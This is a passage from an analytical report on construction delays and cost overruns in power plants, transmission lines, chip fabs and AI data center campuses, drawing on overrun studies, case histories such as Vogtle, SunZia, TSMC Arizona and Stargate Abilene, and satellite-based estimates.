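The evidence on gas plants is less clear, and they matter most to AI campuses because developers who can't get a grid connection mostly turn to gas. Fossil-fuelled plants as a group overran their budgets by less than 10%, but Hurley lists gas plants among the technologies with significant average overruns in both time and cost. Overruns for gas plants probably fall somewhere between those for wind farms and dams, and a planner shouldn't assume that a gas plant will open on time.

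An earlier round of this research gave a worse average. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, in *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, put the mean overrun at 66.3% for 401 projects, with $388 billion of overruns in all. More than three-quarters of those projects went over budget, according to Grist. (The 66.3% is an average per project, so its closeness to the newer study's 67% for total spending is a coincidence.)

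The newer sample's lower average overrun is more likely due to a different mix of projects than to builders improving between 2014 and 2025. If the newer sample contains all 401 old projects with unchanged figures, the 261 additions must have overrun by only about 1% on average. For an average that low, the additions would have to be largely types of project that rarely overrun, such as solar farms.

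The mix of projects also complicates comparisons between countries. Power Magazine reports that costs grew 74% more in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa in the newer study, and suggests that layers of regulation may be the cause. North America was also the worst region by a wide margin in the 2014 data, but the gap disappeared once the researchers removed nuclear plants. It is therefore not clear that an American gas plant or wind farm needs a more pessimistic forecast because of its location.

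### Does risk jump above 1,561 megawatts?

Sovacool and Ryu also used regressions to look for the project size at which overruns get worse. They found breakpoints at 1,280 and 1,561 megawatts, and projects above the higher one had disproportionately large cost increases. Ryu concludes that planners may need to reconsider very large energy projects. A two-gigawatt AI campus would be well above both breakpoints.

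The threshold is an unreliable guide to AI campuses. In the 2014 sample, the average dam had a capacity of 1,865 megawatts and the average nuclear project 987, compared with 39 for solar farms and 35 for wind farms. A project above the 1,561-megawatt threshold was therefore very likely to be a dam or a nuclear station, and the threshold may mostly mark the size above which the sample contains few other kinds of project.

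The older study, *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014), examined six hypotheses about the causes of overruns. It compared projects by size within each technology, which is the better test. According to Grist's summary, bigger dams overran more, and nuclear plants overran whatever their size. Among fossil plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines, the bigger projects had fewer overruns. A campus of several similar buildings is more like a wind farm than a dam in this respect, because a dam is useless until nearly all of it is finished.

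### Vogtle, a late nuclear plant

The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia are the standard American example of a late power plant. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), construction began in 2009 and the original cost estimate was $14 billion. The planned opening dates below come from *Southern Company’s Troubled Vogtle Nuclear Project* (Schlissel 2022), and the actual dates come from S&P Global (2024). The Associated Press calculated the final costs, which appear in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*.

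| | Planned | Actual | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 opens | April 2016 | July 2023 | 87 months |
| Unit 4 opens | April 2017 | April 2024 | 84 months |
| Cost to the owners | $14 billion | $31 billion | 121% |
| Cost including the contractor's payment | $14 billion | $34.7 billion | 148% |

The last row adds $3.7 billion that Westinghouse, the original contractor, paid the owners so it could leave the job. The figures appear to be in nominal dollars, so inflation accounts for part of the increase. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution blames poor construction quality, among other problems.

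Vogtle Unit 3 took about twice as long as planned, counting from 2009. Sovacool and Ryu found that costs rise sharply once a delay exceeds 87.5% of the planned duration, when owners tend to restructure the whole project. Unit 3 passed that point. Vogtle did worse than the average nuclear plant on both cost and time, but it was not exceptional. The average cost overrun is 102.5%, so many other plants must have more than doubled in cost too.

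The forecasts were too optimistic even late in construction. In January 2022, the thirteenth year of construction, the owners still estimated that commercial operation would start that year, according to Schlissel. Unit 3 started in July 2023.

Data center operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small modular nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Optimists expect the next plants to go better, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis cited by Power Magazine estimates that the next two reactors of Vogtle's design would cost $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt, compared with about $15,000 for Vogtle.

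The history offers little support for them. Sovacool and Ryu found that experience reduced overruns for wind and solar after 1976 but not for nuclear plants, where safety requirements and complexity grew faster than builders learned. Small reactors that arrive in pieces from a factory might behave more like wind turbines, but there are too few finished ones to say. Until there are, a planner should treat the opening dates of these reactors the way one would treat Vogtle's. (Reactors in China have usually gone up much faster.)

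### SunZia, a line that was quick to build and slow to permit

SunZia is a 550-mile transmission line that carries wind power from central New Mexico to south-central Arizona. Its owner, Pattern Energy, also built the wind farm at its eastern end. Most of the dates below come from SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
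| 2006 or 2008 | Development begins |
| January 2015 | The federal Bureau of Land Management approves the route across its land |
| September 2016 | The bureau and the developer sign a 50-year right-of-way |
| 2022 | Pattern Energy buys the project; the design changes from two alternating-current lines to one direct-current line |
| May 2023 | The western grid's reliability council accepts the new design |
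| September 2023 | Construction starts |
| December 2023 | Pattern Energy completes its financing |
| 2025 | The line first carries power |
| June 2026 | The line and wind farm are fully operational |

The Miami Herald traces the idea for the project to 2006, while *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (Groom, 2026) dates development from 2008. The Herald attributes the long wait to changes of ownership, slow permits and major redesigns. Environmental groups also opposed the route because it crosses a river valley that migrating birds use.

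Once construction started, SunZia went almost exactly to plan. S&P Global (2023) reported that the December 2023 financing valued the line and wind farm at $11 billion, and Groom gives the same figure at completion. Pattern Energy, the owner, told state legislators in its presentation *Pattern In New Mexico* that it planned construction for 2023 to 2026. It says in *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026) that the project finished on time and on budget.

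An owner's statement about its own budget deserves some caution. The $11 billion is a rounded figure for the line and wind farm together, so it could hide an overrun of a few percent, or a larger one on the line offset by savings on the turbines, but not one on the scale of Vogtle's. The wind farm has a capacity of 3,650 megawatts, more than twice Sovacool and Ryu's threshold, but it consists of 916 turbines (Hodge 2026, *Largest wind farm in the United States slated to begin commercial operations*), and a crew that has built hundreds of turbines can predict quite well how long the next will take.

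SunZia's construction took 33 months, about a seventh of the time since the project began. An overrun statistic that starts at the final investment decision counts only those months, so it would count SunZia as a success. It would leave out a line whose developer gave up after ten years of permit hearings. The average underrun of 3.6% for transmission lines covers only what happens after a project is cleared for construction.

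Power Magazine reports that builders completed only 322 miles of transmission lines of 345 kilovolts or more in the United States in 2024. The Department of Energy's target is 5,000 miles a year. SunZia alone is longer than the 2024 total. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who supported SunZia throughout, told Reuters that permitting decisions should take five or six years rather than 17. Even at that pace, a line that entered permitting in 2027 would be approved in 2032 or 2033 and carry power about three years later.

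### What a campus waits for

Most campus owners don't build a long-distance line. They apply for a grid connection, order equipment and wait. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gave typical waits in an April 2026 report on energy and AI:

- a grid connection takes as long as five to ten years in many places
- a gas turbine takes around five years to arrive
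- a transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, takes two to three years on average

The agency also counts switchgear, which controls and cuts off the current, among the supplies that constrain new data centers. These waits are lead times (the time from ordering something until the buyer can use it), not overruns. A five-year wait for a connection makes a campus late only if the owner promised customers it would be ready in two years, or if the utility restarts its studies and the wait grows to seven years.

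An AI campus waits for its building, transformers and grid connection at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose the building is scheduled to take two years, the transformers three and the grid connection five. If the building takes 40% longer than planned, it is finished in 2.8 years and the campus still opens on time, but the same overrun on the grid connection delays the opening by two years. Where power is the bottleneck, as it already has been for some AI campuses, ordinary construction overruns therefore matter less and the reliability of the utility's date matters far more.

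Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in queues for grid connections, including power plants, batteries and large customers such as data centers, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Power Magazine reports that the United States queue totals about 2,300 gigawatts, almost double the country's installed capacity. Solar and wind projects there wait five years or more, up from two in 2008. Grid operators have to study requests to supply power as well as requests from data centers to draw it, so each kind of request adds to the wait for the other.

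In Texas, large customers had asked for about 63 gigawatts of power by December 2024 and for more than 230 by January 2026. By April the total was more than five times the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build most of this, but grid operators can't easily tell which requests are serious, and a speculative project can take up study time that a real one needs.

The IEA estimates that grids could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the stalled projects in the near term if operators installed equipment that lets existing lines carry more power and offered more flexible connections. A data center with a flexible connection must draw less power when the grid is under strain, but it may connect years earlier. That could well be worthwhile for a campus that has batteries.

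In November 2026 the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* compared plans for data centers with the grids that would supply them. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than the whole area's current peak demand if all were built, according to a Chinese news summary, Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Plans far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The IEA doesn't expect all of these projects to go ahead. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites alone have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand.

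The IEA's forecast is far below the sum of the plans. It expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Spread evenly over a year, the increase is a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts. Data centers don't run at full power all the time, so their connections would have to be somewhat larger, but the requests in Texas alone are still several times what the IEA expects the world to add.

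### On-site gas

Developers who won't wait for the grid can build a gas plant on the campus, the most common form of on-site power. The IEA's June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, put the American pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts, which includes every announced project, whether or not it is ever finished. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction had begun at only about one-fifth of the projects, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

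A campus that generates its own power exchanges one set of delays for another:

| Source of delay | Campus on the grid | Campus with on-site gas |
|---|---|---|
| Connection queue and grid upgrades | Yes | No, unless it also wants the grid |
| Permits for new transmission lines | Sometimes | No |
| Delivery of gas turbines | No | Yes |
| Construction of a power plant | Not by the campus owner | Yes |
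| Transformers and switchgear | Yes | Yes |

An isolated campus also needs spare generating capacity because it can't draw power from a grid when a turbine breaks. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the campus's demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts for a one-gigawatt campus. AI chips make reliable supply harder because their demand can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second, and gas plants have difficulty adjusting their output that quickly. The usual solution is to add batteries, which also have to be ordered and installed.

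Whether on-site gas saves time depends mostly on when the developer ordered the turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. A developer who orders in January 2027 and waits five years gets turbines in early 2032, and then still has to install them. Where the wait for a grid connection is five to ten years, applying in the same month would lead to power between 2032 and 2037. On-site gas would therefore save this developer no time compared with the shortest grid wait, and several years compared with the longest. A developer who reserved turbines in 2024 may have power years before any neighbour who relies on the grid. The IEA says it isn't clear that on-site generation is faster for data centers at scale.

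Owners can start on-site plants in stages, so part of a campus can open when three of ten turbines are running. A campus that needs a new substation, by contrast, may get no power until the substation is ready. Most data center operators still prefer the grid in the long run, according to the IEA, so many of those with on-site plants will probably stay in the connection queue while they burn gas.

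## Are new chip factories built on time?

An AI campus needs chips as well as power, and the fabs that make chips are also megaprojects. Recent fabs have a mixed record of finishing on time. Some had serious construction problems, but the longest delays happened because the owner had too few customers and chose to slow down. Strong demand for AI chips has now mostly removed that cause, so the record probably overstates how late the next AI chip fabs will be.

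### How companies build a fab

In the United States, permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. VerWey warned in 2021 that federal subsidies might also trigger a full environmental review, which took 4.5 years on average for 1,276 projects of all kinds. (Congress exempted many subsidised fabs in 2024.)

Builders then put up the shell around a clean room, a hall kept almost free of dust because a single speck can ruin a chip. The owner can order tools while the shell goes up, but installers can't start until the clean room is ready. A single tool for printing the finest patterns on a chip arrives in 40 freight containers, which fill three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

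Once the whole production line is running, engineers work to raise the yield, the share of chips that function. They can't do much of this in advance, because yield depends on hundreds of steps working together. A wafer, the disc of silicon that holds the chips, also takes months to pass through those steps. Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

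TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has built more of these plants than anyone. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, as SemiWiki reports. A fab that TSMC approves in January 2027 would therefore start production in 2029 or early 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and early 2032. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes longer, five to seven years, to develop the next manufacturing process, build capacity for it and ramp it up.

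### Construction times by country

The best data on build times are still those VerWey compiled for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which cover about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average fab took 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
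| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The gaps between regions are modest over the whole period but widened towards the end. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. American builders may have slowed because they lost practice or because fabs became more complicated. Taiwan's fabs also became more complicated, but its average rose only from 610 days to 642.

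Newer figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, are 38 months for the United States, 34 for Europe and 19 or 20 for Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American figure to slow permitting and to builders not working around the clock. Experience probably matters too. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says that the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, so few American builders know how to do it.

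VerWey found that American fabs of the 2010s took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones, measured from the start of construction. The claim that American fabs take twice as long needs some care, because Exyte's figures include permitting and design, and TechSpot's 20 months for Taiwan is for a single very large fab.

The claim that fabs cost twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan is roughly true of construction, but the tools cost about the same everywhere. If the shell accounts for 20 to 40% of a Taiwanese fab's cost, doubling the cost of the shell raises the total by 20 to 40%.

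VerWey's data contain no planned dates, so they can't provide a base rate for overruns. That would require comparing each project's planned and actual dates.

### Promised and actual dates

The table covers TSMC's fabs in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, along with Intel's first fab in Ohio and Samsung's in Taylor, Texas, as they stood in early December 2026. The dates are for the start of production.

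| Fab | First promised | Actual or current date | Main cause of any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona 1 | 2024 | Late 2024 | Too few skilled installers, a delay that TSMC mostly made up |
| TSMC Arizona 2 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | Mainly customer demand |
| TSMC Arizona 3 | By 2030 | By 2030 | None |
| TSMC Arizona 4 | No date | No date; site preparation | None |
| TSMC Arizona 5 | No date | No date; construction just begun | None |
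| Intel Ohio 1 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Too few customers |
| Samsung Taylor | Second half of 2024 | 2027, after trial runs | Too few customers |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Kumamoto 2 | Late 2027 | 2028 | Switch to a more advanced process |

When TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab, it planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021 on what its chairman, Mark Liu, later called "an aggressive schedule", according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. In July 2023 Liu postponed production to 2025 because too few workers in Arizona knew how to install the tools. Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* that TSMC sent in hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan. But volume production began in the fourth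 quarter of 2024.

The fab opened in the year TSMC had first promised, even though TSMC had later told investors that it wouldn't. The schedule overrun was about 30% if the original target was January 2024, and zero if it was December. The fab took about 43 months from the start of construction to opening, longer than the American average of 30 months in the 2010s. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix.

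TSMC (2022) promised the second Arizona fab for 2026 and later postponed it to 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of that month's earnings call.

Builders finished the structure in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of the first tools in the fourth quarter of 2026. That gap of about a year is good evidence that construction wasn't the bottleneck.

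The second fab's new date leaves little slack. TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first tools at the first fab in December 2022, nearly two years before volume production there. The second fab has about a year at most between the same two steps. Faster work is plausible, because TSMC's crews have now done the job once in Arizona. The third fab has a much easier target. Its tools are due in September 2027, so even at the first fab's pace it would start production in the second half of 2029.

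The budget for Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, mostly because the project's scope expanded. The 2020 plan was for one fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or $600,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. By December 2022 the plan was $40 billion for two fabs with a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month, or $800,000 per wafer. The total had more than tripled, while the cost per unit of capacity had risen by a third. The second fab's more advanced process probably explains part of that increase. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the $265 billion covers 12 fabs and packaging plants. That averages about $22 billion each.

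Intel's project in Ohio is much further behind. In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs for $20 billion, with production to start in 2025. It now plans to finish building the first in 2030 and the second in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026). *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026) puts the budget at $28 billion, 40% above the original figure without adjusting for inflation. The first fab had reached only its basement level when Intel received its first federal payment in May 2026.

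Intel says it adjusts the timeline of its Ohio fab to customer demand (Vugrincic, 2026, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*). An owner's account of its own delay warrants some suspicion, but other evidence supports this one. Intel also cancelled fabs in three countries (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*), and construction trouble in Ohio would not easily explain those cancellations.

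James adds that Intel then ran out of capacity. It can't quickly make up the lost years, because workers were still putting up the steel frame in October 2026, and the clean room, tools and yield work all come after that. A delay that began for lack of customers can therefore continue after demand returns.

Samsung's fab in Taylor is a milder case. Samsung announced it in November 2021 at $17 billion, with operations due in the second half of 2024. It then struggled to find customers until July 2025, when Tesla signed a contract for $16.5 billion of chips. The fab still had to wait for a product, because Samsung finished designing its version of Tesla's AI5 chip only in July 2026, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the investment now exceeds $17 billion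 and that full-scale production should start in early 2027.

News reports about Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, use "production" loosely. In September 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that the fab had started production ahead of time. Two months later, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) forecast trial runs in the second half of December and commercial production in 2027. By that forecast, commercial production will start more than two years late.

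TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto had the smoothest schedule. TSMC announced in 2021 that production would begin by the end of 2024, and it did, according to Futu (2025). The budget rose from about $7 billion to $8.6 billion within months, when TSMC and its partners added capacity and a more advanced process. The fab had two advantages over the American ones, because it makes less advanced chips and Japan builds fabs faster than any other country in VerWey's data.

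TSMC planned to open the second Kumamoto fab by the end of 2027. When TrendForce (2025) reported in October 2025 that construction had begun, TSMC had not settled on a date for ramping up production. In April 2026, TSMC said the fab would use its 3-nanometre process, which suits AI chips, and start production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan. AI demand is the likely reason for this change in scope.

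Construction trouble clearly caused only one delay in this small group, of less than a year at the first Arizona fab. The two longest delays were due to a lack of customers. Nine fabs are too few for a reference class, and TSMC, which owns seven of them, is probably better at building on time than its rivals. Still, forecasters should expect a new TSMC fab with customers waiting to be months late, and should use Ohio as a guide only if AI spending falls. The delay would matter much less in that case, because fewer people would want the fab's chips.

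### Memory and packaging plants

An AI chip usually combines one or more processor dies (bare pieces of silicon) with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. Processor fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants therefore have to expand together. If processor output doubles while memory output grows by 30%, manufacturers can make only about 30% more AI chips of the same design.

Packaging was already a constraint in October 2025, when TSMC described its capacity as tight, according to Futu. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, including 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, making masks (the stencils for printing chips) and other items. It is building 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years, some for advanced chips and some for packaging.

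TSMC applied for a permit for its first packaging plant in Arizona around January 2026 and began early construction later that year, but it hasn't said when the plant will open. Until it opens, wafers made in Arizona will have to be packaged at other plants, so a new American fab doesn't by itself create an American supply of finished AI chips.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC mass-produces packages five times as large as the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions 9 and 14 times as large, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. Larger packages take up more of a plant's capacity, so the number of packages can grow more slowly than capacity does. TSMC hopes to contain the cost by assembling chips on large panels, which it expects to do in mass production within a few years.

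Memory makers face similar lead times. In April 2024, SK hynix, a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, announced that a plant in Indiana to package this memory would start production in the second half of 2028, more than four years later. Micron, another supplier, sped up when demand was strong, as TSMC did. It said in December 2025 that its new fab in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, somewhat earlier than planned.

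### When late fabs would limit AI computing

A late data center reduces available computing immediately, because existing chips have to wait for power, while a late fab reduces it years later. Most AI chips sold in the next two years will come from plants already running, and TSMC can get more chips from these plants without finishing a new building. TSMC is converting tools in Taiwan from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process, raising the output of existing lines and moving work between process generations.

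It could also give AI a larger share of what it makes. Phone chips brought in 22% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 66% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. Phone chip sales fell 4% that quarter, while high-performance computing sales grew 20%. Not every production line for phone chips can make AI chips, but many of the advanced ones can.

Chip supply is nevertheless already a limit. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said that their own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI and that big cloud customers had arranged their power five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC knows about its own shortage first-hand but hears about power from its customers, so its comment on power is weaker evidence than the grid queues.

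This shortage seems to have arisen mostly because TSMC planned too few fabs. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), TSMC historically stopped adding capacity for a process once it reached its target, and it made an exception for 3-nanometre chips only when AI demand exceeded its plans. Overrun statistics would miss this kind of shortfall because they only cover fabs that were planned.

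Of the new 3-nanometre fabs, the second Arizona fab is due in the third quarter of 2027, an extra fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028, and the second Kumamoto fab sometime in 2028. If each takes one to two years to ramp up, they should reach full output between late 2028 and 2030.

A simple example shows how the damage from a delay would build up. Suppose existing plants can make 100 units of AI chips a year, and new fabs are due to add 10 units in 2028, 30 in 2029 and 60 in 2030. If every new fab is a year late:

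| Year | Planned supply | Supply with a one-year delay | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2028 | 110 | 100 | 9% |
| 2029 | 130 | 110 | 15% |
| 2030 | 160 | 130 | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the ramp-up times. Late fabs would hardly affect AI computing in 2027, would start to limit it during 2028 and would matter most around 2030. Packaging the chips and installing them in data centers would add some months to each date.

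The example assumes that all the fabs are late together, which could happen. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, more than ever before. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in July 2026 that the company foresaw no bottlenecks because it plans its capacity with tool suppliers well in advance. That planning addresses the supply of tools, but the Arizona project in 2023 was short of people who could install them, and several new fabs will need people with those skills at the same time.

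## Have individual AI campuses met their dates and budgets?

Most AI campuses that have opened and had a known target date were a few months late. These delays are short compared with those at Vogtle or Intel's Ohio fab. But AI companies plan to build in months rather than the years typical of other industries, so some of the delays are large as a percentage of the planned schedule. The evidence on cost is much weaker, because the early and late figures for a campus rarely cover the same things.

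### How long a campus takes to build

Companies seldom announce the day a building starts running chips, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI can get a low-resolution satellite image of a site about every three days, which is enough to spot land clearing if clouds don't block the view. Its analysts use sharper images, which are rarer, to measure chillers and cooling towers and estimate power from the cooling capacity. This works because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. If a building still lacks cooling or power equipment 150 days after its roof goes on, they wait for the equipment to appear before counting the building as operational.

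The errors can be large because the same chillers can remove twice or half as much heat as the model assumes, depending on fan speed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch also measures power in two ways. IT power is what the chips and other computing equipment need, while facility power includes cooling and other overheads and is usually 20% to 50% higher. A campus with 750 megawatts of IT power and overheads that add a third has one gigawatt of facility power. The times below run from the start of land clearing and come from Epoch's pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*.

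| Campus | Land clearing | Time to first operation | Time to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 16 months | About 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | 30 months | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | Not reached |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | 41 months | Not reached |

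Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. None of the leading campuses had reached a gigawatt, so the range consisted largely of forecasts. By July 2026, Epoch AI put the median at 2 to 2.5 years, though it still calls this base rate unproven. For a campus in Milam County, Texas, it added a year to the date the median implied because it considers delays more likely than speedups.

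Some of the spread comes from which start date is used for a project. Meta's Prometheus started as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Measured from that switch, it took less than a year to start operating.

Epoch's 2025 post also forecast when five campuses would pass one gigawatt of facility power, and those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

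| Campus | Forecast in November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Between April and August 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached; about 0.9 GW at most |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by late November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

All five were late, although Epoch was forecasting only two to eight months ahead and had pictures of the half-finished buildings. If early and late were equally likely, all five would be late about 3% of the time. The real probability is higher, because one method produced all five forecasts and its errors are probably correlated. Epoch also now expects Fairwater Atlanta to be smaller than it did in 2025, and it has removed several buildings from its count for Prometheus after learning that they weren't for AI.

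### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI campuses across the United States. The first is in Abilene, where the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe decided to build its own gas plant instead of relying only on the grid. The wait for large turbines was as long as seven years, so Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from jet engines.

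Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, has never measured a faster build than the first two buildings. They took 12 months from the start of vertical construction in September 2024 to Crusoe's announcement that they were operational, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 15 months, presumably from an earlier starting date.

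Epoch doubts that both buildings were fully running by then. Trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second building in late September 2025, and Epoch dates its full operation to 24 December, 15 months after vertical construction began.

Buildings 3 and 4 were slower to open. Crusoe started them in March 2025 and planned to finish in March 2026, according to building permits. Cleanview reported in June 2026 that they still weren't online, but Epoch estimates that they started running in late May. Oracle's own statements give firmer limits on the date. It had only 200 megawatts, or two buildings' worth, operating in Abilene on 22 April and had delivered six buildings by 10 September, so buildings 3 and 4 took between 13 and 18 months.

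The length of the delay depends on whether the permit date marks the end of construction or the start of operation. For another Stargate campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to each permit's completion date to allow for installation and testing. Applied here, that rule would turn a March permit date into a September start, and Buildings 3 and 4 would not be late. Both buildings looked complete from above in late March, which fits that reading. But Epoch thinks Building 2 was operating on about its permit date, so Buildings 3 and 4 were probably a few months late.

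Oracle gave no date in September for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they started running around 1 November, judging by the pace of the earlier buildings, and that the campus now has 824 megawatts of IT power. If so, the whole campus took about 29 months. Crusoe had aimed for two years, according to Epoch's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Customers can also get less computing than an opening date suggests. Cleanview, citing The Information, notes that the first buildings in Abilene went offline for days at a time during their first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment.

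Abilene is also the clearest example of measurement error. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, counting four buildings. Oracle's 200-megawatt figure, equivalent to about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, came out five days later, and Epoch AI then halved its estimate. It also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

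Epoch AI later made a similar correction for Prometheus. In June 2026, it estimated that the campus had the computing power of 680,000 Nvidia H100 chips as of 18 May, but its page for the campus now lists 419,000 for the same date. Both errors made a campus look further along than it was. Such errors are to be expected with satellite images, because a finished building that engineers are still testing looks much like a working one. (One of Epoch's clues in Abilene was that fewer cars were parked outside the new buildings.) New satellite-based estimates probably understate delays, and dates that a company has confirmed deserve more weight.

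### Campuses that had power and campuses that waited for it

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which runs Anthropic's models, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did, using ordinary grid power. Its first seven buildings were operating by June 2025. Cleanview and Epoch both say its facility power passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much by Cleanview's count. New Carlisle's IT power alone passed a gigawatt in October.

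New Carlisle is better evidence of speed than of punctuality, because both firms compare it with its rivals rather than with a date Amazon promised. Amazon's own milestones are hard to use. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the campus became fully operational in October 2025, although only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running then. The same article counts construction time from September 2024, seven months after the land clearing that Epoch saw. Later buildings have slipped a little too. In June 2026 Epoch expected Buildings 17 and 18 to open that month, but it now expects them in October.

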